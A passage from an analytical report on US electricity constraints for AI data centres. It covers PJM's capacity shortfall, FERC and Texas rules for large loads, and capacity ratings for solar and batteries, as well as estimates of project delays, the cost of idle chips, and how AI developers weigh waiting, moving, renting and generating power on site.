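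A shortfall would force PJM to run the system with slimmer reserves and more risk (PJM, 2026), but it does not mean that the lights will go out. PJM's reserve for 2028/29 is 14.7%, below the 20% at which it expects to run short on one day in ten years. A data centre can still connect in a region with negative headroom. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that skilled developers find pockets of spare capacity that the utilities have missed. Headroom is better evidence of how hard a region's utilities will find it to keep their promises than of when a particular site will be connected.

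The shortfall also depends on PJM's demand forecast. PJM expected its peak to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW. Each megawatt of peak demand requires 0.9401 MW of firm capacity, so the 2028/29 shortfall would disappear if PJM had overestimated peak demand by about 7.3 GW, roughly a quarter of the growth it expects from data centres. Double-counted requests could cause such an overestimate, and PJM has introduced a standard process for utilities to report how likely each new load is to appear.

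High prices have so far brought little new supply. PJM's capacity auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to the regulated cap of $325 for 2028/29, but new plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW of firm capacity in the latest auction. The 1 GW site in the example would raise PJM's requirement by 1,128 MW, more than twice that amount. The cap limits what a new plant can earn. PJM also held the auction only about 23 months before the capacity was due, while a new gas plant takes at least four years.

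Power supply is tighter in some areas than in the region as a whole. PJM calculates how much power each area would need to import in an emergency and how much its lines could carry. For 2029/30, the lines could not carry enough into the Chicago area or Dominion's zone, which includes the data centres of northern Virginia. Chicago's import limit dropped by 68% in one year, partly because of data centre growth. In the previous round, late transmission projects had reduced the limit for Dominion's zone, so a late grid project can delay unrelated customers.

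Similar strains are appearing outside PJM. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising past 20 GW by 2030, while new data centres add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, expects 13 of its 23 assessment areas to face shortfalls over the next decade.

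### Why solar and batteries count for less than their size

In 2025 the United States added 27.2 GW of large solar plants and 15 GW of batteries, together 79% of new capacity. Their firm capacity is much lower than those figures. Grid operators rate each type of plant by its effective load carrying capability, which measures how much one more megawatt of it would help when the system is closest to running short.

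Solar plants in a region all produce at about the same time. The first ones reduce the afternoon peak, which moves the hours of greatest risk to the evening, when solar output is falling, so each extra panel helps less. In some congested parts of Texas, planners now give new solar no credit.

Batteries lose value in a different way, because a four-hour battery can cover a shortage of only up to four hours. Once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk is mostly longer shortages, which another four-hour battery does little to relieve. Longer-duration batteries start with a higher rating, but that rating will also fall as more of them join the grid.

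PJM lowers the ratings of gas plants as well, because cold weather can knock out many of them at once. The ratings in the table come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*. The last column shows how much of each resource would be needed to provide the 1,128 MW of firm capacity for the example site.

| Resource | Rating 2028/29 | Rating 2029/30 | Size needed at the 2028/29 rating |
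|---|---|---|---|
| Solar that tracks the sun | 10% | 7% | 11,280 MW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 3,320 MW |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% | 1,910 MW |
| Gas combustion turbine | 67% | 59% | 1,680 MW |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 78% | 75% | 1,450 MW |
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 1,180 MW |

The ratings measure firm capacity rather than energy, and a solar plant with a low rating can still replace a great deal of gas over a year. Solar plants and batteries can also contribute more together than separately. At PJM's 2028/29 ratings, though, all the solar plants and batteries built in 2025 would count as less than 12 GW of firm capacity.

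### New rules for large customers in 2026

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers larger than 20 MW to the grid. According to FERC's summary of the case, one question was whether customers who agree to cut their power use could have their connection studies completed within 60 days. FERC chose not to write a single rule at that stage, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators either to defend their existing rules or to propose better ones.

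FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued to PJM, concerns new customers of 50 MW or more at a single site that connect at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC found that PJM's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable, and gave PJM and the companies that own its power lines 60 days to answer. It wanted clear application and study procedures, a standard agreement on who pays for upgrades, and new services for customers willing to limit their use. It also told PJM to explain within 30 days how it would find enough power plants. FERC wanted any changes to disrupt signed deals as little as possible, so the new procedures may not replace a buyer's existing agreement.

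In its main response, filed on 16 November 2026, PJM proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in one 12-month process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM expects this to take half as long as the present process. Applications would open in late November 2027. A data centre that applied then would have its completed study at the end of 2028, two years after the filing, and any upgrades would be built after that. FERC still has to approve the plan.

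PJM had less success with the shortage of supply. In August it asked FERC to let it cut power to large new customers first in an emergency, unless they had brought their own generation or otherwise secured supply by June 2027. FERC rejected that part in October and left the order of cuts to the states, though it let PJM set up a registry of large customers, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM also planned a one-off purchase of up to 6,831 MW of new firm capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. FERC suspended the purchase until 28 February 2027 over doubts about who would pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The plants need only be in service by the year that starts in June 2032, so few are likely to help a site due in 2028.

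Texas writes its own rules because its main grid lies largely outside FERC's authority. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission approved Batch Zero, a single study of all qualifying projects of 75 MW or more. Most projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The 1,200 MW site in the example would need $60 million, which would deter someone who holds an option on land but not a company about to spend billions on chips.

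The Texas schedule has moved repeatedly. The March draft set a deadline of 29 January 2027 for results, and the version the commission approved in June moved it to 9 April, with a final plan for new transmission lines due in the autumn. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. ERCOT paused the study the same day and stopped giving new data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on.

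As of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Some news outlets took the mid-November end of a separate freeze on state environmental permits to mean that Texas had lifted all its restrictions. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later, so no one can yet confirm the schedule of a developer who signed in July relying on the April date.

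Texas is also still carrying out Senate Bill 6, its 2025 law on large loads. On 5 November the commission's staff asked for comments on a standard contract for large customers. The customer would pay the full cost of its own connection equipment and face a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract. ERCOT could reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in some circumstances. The minimum bill would discourage developers from requesting more power than they need, but a customer whose chips arrive late could have to pay for electricity it cannot use.

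### Connecting sooner by agreeing to cut demand

Grid operators size lines and reserves for a few extreme hours, so a customer that can reduce its use in those hours needs less new equipment. For 2028/29, the grid operator PJM counts 91% of a customer's commitment to cut demand as firm capacity, a higher share than it counts for a new gas plant.

Texas's Batch Zero study gives each project in the middle category a firm allocation, which it can draw at any time. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that a project can draw more, up to its full request, if it agrees to follow ERCOT's instructions at all times. ERCOT does not guarantee any of the extra power. Projects can also combine the grid connection with on-site generation.

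The example site might receive a firm allocation of 300 MW and accept ERCOT's control over the other 900 MW. If ERCOT held it to 300 MW for 200 hours in a year, the site would lose 180,000 MWh, or about 1.7% of its annual use at full load. For 2,000 hours, the loss would be about 17%. If the site refused control, it would go without 75% of its supply in every hour until the upgrades were finished. The developer would still need to estimate the hours of cuts, and no one can guarantee a number because the limit depends on local lines and on which other projects get built.

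PJM is adopting a similar approach. In December 2025 FERC ordered it to offer new services to data centres that sit beside a power plant. One is a temporary connection that PJM can interrupt until the necessary upgrades are complete. Another lets a customer buy firm service for only part of its demand. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with 900 MW of its own generation, which would buy only 100 MW of firm service from the grid. PJM's November filing would add these services to its rules from March 2027.

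In the worked timeline, a temporary connection could let the site draw its full 1,200 MW in most hours from month 42, when its own transformers arrive. That would cut the gap for the whole site from 36 months to 18, but it would not help before month 42.

A developer can also pay other customers to use less power. Google is funding a Voltus scheme in PJM's region that will collect up to 100 MW of demand reductions from local businesses and homes to offset the growth of Google's data centres, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*. The full 100 MW would cover about a twelfth of the example site's demand.

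AI developers once treated any interruption as unacceptable, and some still do, but others now accept limited outages. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and aim for only 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of outage a year. The 200 hours of partial cuts above are equivalent to 150 hours with the whole site off, so even a developer with Meta's tolerance would want batteries or generators to cover part of them. SemiAnalysis still expects on-site power to matter more than flexible demand, but this is a forecast of what developers will choose, and the rules that make flexible connections attractive are barely a year old.

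### What idle chips cost

In the autumn of 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast that Microsoft's problem had shifted from a shortage of chips to a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready. Without them, it risked having chips in stock that it could not plug in. The remark covers unfinished buildings as well as a lack of power, though it is often cited as evidence of a power shortage. Microsoft was still short of capacity in April 2026. According to Rabobank, it and the four other largest buyers all reported that demand exceeded what they could supply, and that they would spend more if construction schedules and equipment allowed.

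To estimate the loss, suppose that the chips and servers for 1 GW of IT power cost $30 billion, or about $54,000 for each of 555,000 GPUs at 1.8 kW. Suppose also that they are worth using for five years after delivery. Each month of idleness then uses up one sixtieth of their life:

$30 billion ÷ 60 = $0.5 billion per gigawatt per month

In the worked timeline, the site accumulates 34.5 gigawatt-months of idle chips before month 60: 3 before the second half is ready, 18 while the whole site is ready but has no power, and 13.5 while it runs at a quarter of its capacity. At this rate the loss is about $17 billion, more than half the cost of the chips. No sensible buyer that knew the grid date would take delivery on that schedule. The more realistic risk is that the utility delays the connection after the chips are ordered. If 500 MW promised for 2027 arrives in 2029, about 417 MW of chips sit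 idle for 24 months, and the owner loses $5 billion of their service life.

Rabobank's analysts estimate that idle GPU clusters cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year, including lost revenue, but they don't give a cluster size. This report's estimate is $6 billion a year for a gigawatt, excluding lost revenue, so the two are consistent if the analysts assumed a smaller cluster.

The five-year assumption matters more than the price. A stored chip ties up money, and although it does not wear out, it loses value because newer chips do more work for each unit of electricity and customers pay less for old ones. If its value falls by 30% a year, it loses 51% in two idle years, compared with 40% on the straight-line method, and the loss on the 417 MW rises from $5 billion to about $6.4 billion.

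Owners with several sites can avoid some of this loss by sending the chips to a hall that already has power, though a later order then has to wait. A developer with a single large site cannot do this, and one that rents from a cloud company may lose the chips meant for its late hall to another customer.

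## Estimating how much scheduled capacity will be late

Before relying on a scheduled date, a buyer wants to know how often the industry misses such dates. In 2026, two research firms gave answers that look incompatible.

The pessimistic estimate comes from Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects. In the firm's February report, *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 would be late. Sightline was tracking 777 data centres of more than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible construction, although a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

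Taken literally, those build times would make all 11 GW late, or 69% of the total. Wang's lower figure is based on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects moved their dates without much notice. Under Wang's estimate, 8 to 11 GW would arrive on time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, so even the low end of that forecast implied a record year.

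The press made the estimate sound worse as it repeated it. In April Bloomberg applied it to the United States, and TechRadar's headline, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, presented a forecast of delays as a report of cancellations. Sightline had counted only nine cancelled projects, according to Latitude Media (2026).

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied that their forecast for North America at the end of 2026 had moved in six months by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased ones. They argued that Sightline's total included projects nobody should have expected in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no work on the site. APR Energy promised the first phase of a 400 MW campus in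 Texas for early 2026 while it was still looking for a developer and a customer.

They also thought Sightline's figure of 5 GW under construction was far too low. By their satellite count, the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that on their own sites.

Both firms have a commercial interest in what they publish. Sightline Climate (2026) names EDF, NextEra and Southern Company among its clients, and the firm used the 30–50% finding to launch a newsletter for the power industry. It has since renamed itself Currence and sells a product that links data centre projects to power projects. SemiAnalysis sells capacity forecasts to technology companies and investors, so it benefits if readers believe that its forecasts hold steady and cheaper ones fail. Both firms give their full site lists only to paying clients.

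### How the denominator produces both results

Suppose companies have announced 1,000 MW for a given year, and a cloud company is building another 300 MW without announcing a date. One researcher adds up the announcements, while another studies permits and satellite images in January and forecasts only the capacity that looks achievable.

| Sites | Announced (MW) | January forecast (MW) | Running in December (MW) |
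|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' halls, equipment on site | 400 | 400 | 380 |
| New builder's campus, shell started | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Campuses with no permits or customers | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company's hall, no public date | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 780 |

Of the 1,000 MW announced, 480 MW arrived on time, so 52% was late. The January forecast for the same buildings was off by 20 MW out of 800 MW, or 2.5%. Both figures are correct because the first measures late capacity as a share of what was announced, and the second measures forecast error.

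The revision is only 2.5% even though the new builder's customer receives half the capacity its contract promised, because the forecaster had already excluded the other half in January. Small revisions therefore show that a forecaster discounts builders' promises well, not that builders keep them. Early sites can also offset late ones in the total.

The 52% is also misleading for a buyer because it includes campuses that no serious buyer would have signed for. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past its riskiest stage once it has at least two of these, and preferably all three: secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. A buyer can use this test to decide which record of delays is relevant.

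Sightline's 2025 figure is the nearest thing to a public base rate for projects with dates. If each phase has a 26% chance of being late and the delays are independent, a developer with five phases gets all of them on time with a probability of

0.74⁵ ≈ 22%.

If dates that were moved without an announcement count as delays, the delay rate rises to 36% and the probability that every phase is on time falls to 11%. Phases that share a utility or a pipeline tend to be late together, which makes it somewhat more likely that all of them are on time, but also more likely that many are late in the same year.

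The base rate is uncertain because Wang's article gives the 26% as a share of capacity, while Latitude Media gives it as a share of 110 projects. These shares can differ widely when a few sites are very large. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer builders, but QTS, a large, experienced builder that publishes the status of its projects, still had about a quarter of its pipeline of nearly 5 GW under construction after the end-2025 date it had committed to.

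### What had come online by late 2026

Knuhtsen and colleagues cited CoreWeave as evidence that some capacity arrives on time. They had predicted, as the company did, that it would reach 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. CoreWeave (2026) reported that it had passed 1.7 GW by 30 September, three months early and double its capacity at the start of the year. By November it expected more than 1.85 GW by year-end and had raised the low end of its spending range because it would deliver some infrastructure sooner than planned, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

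SemiAnalysis's forecast was thus about 8% too low, although the headlines had suggested it was too high. But some of CoreWeave's growth was capacity that had been due in 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the late Denton site had the computing power of 40,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025 and 130,000 by late February. Each year's total includes the previous year's late sites, so a company can meet an annual target while many of its halls open behind schedule. CoreWeave has more than 4.6 GW under contract, and the 2.9 GW still to come will be a harder test.

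Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its June table gave expected dates for individual sites, six of which were large enough to compare with the five largest sites listed in Epoch AI's *Data centers* in late November. The figures are in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power as the chips being counted.

| Site | June forecast | Expected by | Late November |
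|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,100,000 | 1 July | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 820,000 | 21 June | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 740,000 | 14 June | 769,000 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,000,000 | 1 November | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1,000,000 | 1 October | 770,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 | 15 November | below 769,000 |

Four of the six sites had reached their forecasts. Prometheus was 23% short nearly two months after its date. Cedar Rapids would have ranked third if it had been on time, but it was not in the top five, though its date had passed only days earlier. Together, the six sites were only 1% to 14% short because Colossus 2 had grown well past its forecast.

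Six sites are a small sample, and the test was easy because Epoch AI made these forecasts less than six months ahead, for sites already under construction. The dates were also its own estimates, not the owners' promises. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The gap at Prometheus is smaller than that.

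The same data suggest that Sightline's figure of 5 GW was too low. The five largest sites grew from about 1.8 million H100 equivalents in January to 4.85 million in late November. If each site kept the same mix of chips, that growth required about 2.7 GW of IT power, or 3.3 GW gross at a PUE of 1.2. CoreWeave, which owns none of the five, had added about 0.85 GW by September. Together, the five sites and CoreWeave added more than 4 GW, and Epoch AI tracks 94 other sites.

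The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reported a count closer to Sightline's, with 5.99 GW of US capacity under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 GW a year earlier (Nowak, 2026, *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026*). Property firms mostly track buildings for lease, which may explain why their totals miss much of what cloud companies build for themselves.

Planned power is easy to mistake for running power. Epoch AI's November ranking lists Meta's Hyperion at 1,632 MW, but that is the site's projected IT power in 2028, and the June table showed no computing there before December 2026.

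Sightline's 30–50% range remains believable for announced dates, and SemiAnalysis's small revisions are believable for the total. According to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), neither Sightline's range nor the counts behind it had changed by late July. The estimate therefore did not account for five months of construction.

In SemiAnalysis's June post, Knuhtsen and colleagues played down local bans because they mostly covered places with few data centres, such as Maine, where less than 5 MW was planned. That argument became weaker on 14 July, when New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global (2026). The same month, QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project in Virginia. Such decisions affect capacity due in 2028 more than capacity due in 2026, because sites due in 2026 already had their permits.

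### Whether power is the limit

A late site may lack power, chips or money, and fixing one shortage does not fix the others. Analysts disagree about which shortage limits the industry as a whole.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity, but it assumes this without testing it. Currence makes a similar claim in the CTVC newsletter *The IPO boom is back, baby!* and expects that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues reject claims of mass delays but still put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

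*Thinking fast, building slow*, a study by the insurer Allianz, concludes that generating capacity is not the critical bottleneck in the US. It finds that planned generation looks sufficient on paper, although data centres may absorb nearly half of the new capacity by 2030. PJM, the grid operator that serves Chicago, is a regional exception because it has a shortfall, and plants in other regions do not help its customers.

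Anson Ho and three co-authors argue in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Epoch AI notes in *Gradient Updates* that its newsletters give their authors' views, not necessarily the institute's. As fullmetalresearcher retells it in *The real bottleneck*, the core economic argument is that companies spending enormous sums on chips will pay a premium for reliable electricity.

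The numbers for a 1 GW site show how large that premium could be. The site draws 1,200 MW gross, or about 10.5 million MWh over a year at full load. At an assumed price of $50 per MWh, the electricity costs

10.5 million MWh × $50 ≈ $0.53 billion a year.

Each month of delay costs the owner of such a site about $0.5 billion in idle chips, about as much as doubling its electricity price for a year would cost. Almost any source of power that is available sooner is therefore worth buying.

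Epoch AI may be right about the country over several years while a particular developer still has no power on its contract date. A high bid for a transformer moves one buyer up the queue and another down, and the total supply grows only when manufacturers expand. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that expansion takes two to three years, and that buyers wait three to five years for one part, the bushings in a transformer's tap changer. They also report that some buyers add to supply by buying transformers from Chinese manufacturers, and that Meta is paying the utility Entergy for a dedicated power plant.

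Others see chips as the scarcer input. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Memory is scarce too. Ben Yeh, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said memory costs had risen roughly five-fold and storage costs three-fold since early 2025, according to TechRadar.

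Rising rents for old chips also suggest that new chips, and not only electricity, were hard to get. CoreWeave told investors that rental prices for its Ampere and Hopper chips, Nvidia generations from 2020 and 2022, had risen by 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). If electricity were the only scarce input, owners would replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt, and the old ones would lose value. The evidence is not conclusive, because customers short of working computers will bid up old ones whatever caused the shortage, and replacing the chips in a hall takes time and new cooling.

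Financial worries centre on companies that borrow to build. In the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest, about four times its operating income of $207 million, and it owed about $47 billion. On its 10 November earnings call, finance chief Nitin Agrawal ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. Chief executive Michael Intrator expected customers to provide about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called the company "a structurally challenged business".

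Larger companies are less constrained by funding. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) argues that power is still the bottleneck and that the funding gap affects smaller cloud companies, since Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres from operating cash. But in a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of those four and Oracle overtakes their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, another Epoch AI newsletter cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

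On CoreWeave's November call, Intrator said that almost all of the company's power was online or permitted, and that it could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers at once. The company had raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Executives have an interest in sounding secure about power, and a permitted plant may still lack fuel or turbines. Even so, money looks like a nearer limit than electricity for CoreWeave in late 2026. Electricity is the nearer limit for a developer that has cash and chips but can't connect to the grid until 2031.

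### What a delay does to frontier growth

Epoch AI's finding that the record for IT power at a single site doubles every ten months makes it possible to put a size on a delay. A site that opens *d* months late has the size that the trend reached *d* months earlier. With a doubling time of *T* months,

size relative to trend = 2^(−d/T).

For a twelve-month slip this gives 2^(−1.2), or 44%. Computing power grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per watt. In its June analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the record site's computing power doubles every seven months, so the same delay causes a larger proportional shortfall in computing power than in electric capacity.

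| Delay | Share of trend in IT power (*T* = 10) | Share of trend in computing power (*T* = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 81% | 74% |
| 6 months | 66% | 55% |
| 12 months | 44% | 30% |
| 24 months | 19% | 9% |

The computing column assumes that the late site opens with the chips its owner first ordered. An owner that can swap them for newer ones recovers part of the lost computing.

The table describes a delay that affects every large site at once. If only one is late, another site holds the record. In late November 2026, Colossus 2 led with 1,246 MW, followed by New Carlisle with 1,037 MW. Without Colossus 2, the record would have been 17% lower, or less than three months of growth. Measured by computing power, Abilene would have led in that case with 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, and the record would have been set back by nearly four months.

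A delay of constant length also does not change the growth rate. If every site opens twelve months late, the record still doubles every ten months, but a year behind schedule. Growth slows only if delays keep getting longer. If sites due each year slipped three months further than those due the year before, twelve months of planned growth would take fifteen, and the doubling time would rise from 10 months to 12.5. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expect lengthening waits of this general kind to slow growth.

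An AI developer's total computing capacity matters more to its work than the size of any one site, and most developers rent from several suppliers. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year, which means doubling every six months. Suppose its capacity grows at the same pace and a fifth of what it planned for a given date is late. It then has 80% of its planned capacity, and the setback is

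6 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.9 months.

A developer with a late site can shorten the delay by renting capacity elsewhere, as one did at Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing capacity lies outside the leading developers, so they can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects this room for growth to shrink within a few years. Once the top developers use most of the world's supply, a late site will be harder to replace, and their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry builds.

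## Deciding whether to wait, slow down or generate on site

An AI developer that learns its power will be late can wait for the grid, postpone or scale back its plans, move to another site, rent capacity that is already running, or generate the electricity itself. Large developers have many sites with different problems, so most use several of these options at once.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main drawback | Example |
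|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the grid | Cheap, reliable power | Can take years | Microsoft near Atlanta |
| Postpone or cut | No idle chips, no power plant to pay for | Lost revenue; many contracts still require payment | Oracle in New Mexico, under pressure |
| Move | The new site may already have a connection | Good sites are few, and rivals want them too | Anthropic in Louisiana, Norway and Canada |
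| Rent running capacity | Starts almost at once | High price; the owner may take it back | Anthropic at Colossus 1 |
| Generate on site | No need to wait for the utility | About $5 billion per GW, plus permits, fuel and equipment | SpaceX in Memphis, OpenAI in Shackelford County |

Waiting for a grid connection suits an owner that applied early. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, another SemiAnalysis study (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), notes that the large data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. It puts the average availability of the US grid at 99.93%. An on-site plant needs spare generators to match that, so its electricity usually costs more. Microsoft chose its Fairwater site near Atlanta for its dependable utility supply, and says this lets it do without on-site generation and battery backup for the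 GPUs.

Postponing costs little for a developer that has not yet ordered chips or signed leases, but few large developers are in that position. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reported that about 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations are non-cancellable or payable whether or not it uses the capacity. Sometimes the supplier postpones. In September 2026 Oracle cited force majeure over the New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. This type of contract clause excuses a company when events outside its control keep it from performing. If Oracle's claim holds, OpenAI may have no remedy for the delay.

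A developer that moves looks for a site where someone else has already secured power. Former bitcoin miners are popular landlords because they hold power rights at places such as old aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen plants. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on Anthropic's building programme, describes a 330 MW campus in Louisiana that the former miner Hut 8 launched in October 2026. Computing is due to start there in the second quarter of 2027, far sooner than a new grid connection usually allows. Anthropic also says it is expanding abroad to depend less on the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

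Renting running capacity is the fastest option. When Anthropic took over SpaceX's chips, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for several types of subscriber, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026). The same article gives the terms of a deal for capacity that does not exist yet: $45 billion over six years for about 460 MW at a campus that Nscale, a cloud company, is developing in West Virginia. That comes to

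$45 billion ÷ 72 months ÷ 460 MW ≈ $1.4 million per megawatt a month.

Anthropic pays SpaceX about $2.7 million, roughly twice as much, for capacity it can use immediately, even though the Nscale site is to have newer chips. If Nscale's 460 MW includes cooling, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Some of the premium pays for flexibility, since SpaceX's prospectus allows either side to cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The same terms are also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models.

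Generating on site lets a developer partly control when power becomes available, instead of depending on the utility's schedule. Pandey and colleagues describe how xAI built its first cluster of 100,000 GPUs in four months by renting truck-mounted turbines and engines instead of queuing for new ones. Few later projects can do the same, because the supply of rental machines is small and many more buyers now want them.

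### What a month is worth

The usual argument for an on-site plant is that it pays for itself quickly. SemiAnalysis's cost figure of $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power is in line with other estimates. According to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*, building a gas plant now costs more than $3,000 per kilowatt on average, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. At $3,000 per kilowatt, an off-grid site with 1.5 gigawatts of generation for each gigawatt of IT power would cost $4.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power to supply. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an older Epoch AI estimate of about $3.5 billion.

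SemiAnalysis's estimates of revenue changed much more than the cost did. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that an AI cloud could earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues put the figure at up to $100 billion, with gross margins above 90%. Dividing the cost of the plant by the yearly revenue gives the payback time:

$5 billion ÷ $11 billion a year ≈ 5.5 months

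$5 billion ÷ $100 billion a year ≈ 18 days

Holbrook and colleagues say 20 days, which is what the division gives if it uses gross profit of $90 billion instead of revenue.

Most of the ninefold increase arises because the December figure is what a cloud company earns by renting out GPUs, while the September figure is what an AI developer earns by running its models on those GPUs and selling the output. A cloud company that pays for its own power plant still needs about five months to earn back the money, unless it can raise its rents.

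Figures for Anthropic give a like-for-like comparison. At the end of 2025 its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was $9 billion and it had about 1.4 GW of capacity, according to a memo by its rival OpenAI, which works out at $6.4 billion per gigawatt. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the later run rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for the end of 2026. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate towards 5.5 GW, it was about 4.4 GW at the end of October, and revenue was about $18 billion per gigawatt. On this measure the payback time fell from nine months to a little over three.

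OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt did not improve in the same way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, and its totals imply about $21 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and perhaps 3.9 GW in August, so its annualized revenue was $10 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt at both dates. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look higher, but that can't account for the near-tripling of Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt.

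In *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Parekh cites Vaughan's estimate for a single site, the Louisiana campus, which will have 245 MW of usable compute. Opening it one month early could bring Anthropic an extra $1.3 billion if the company used all that compute to serve paying customers. Leasing the chips would cost roughly $200 million a month. The table puts these estimates on the same scale.

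| Basis | Revenue or rent per GW a year | One month | Payback on a $5 billion plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out GPUs (Pandey and colleagues) | $11 billion | $0.9 billion | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic's average, October 2026 | $18 billion | $1.5 billion | 3.3 months |
| Anthropic's rent to SpaceX | $32 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.9 months |
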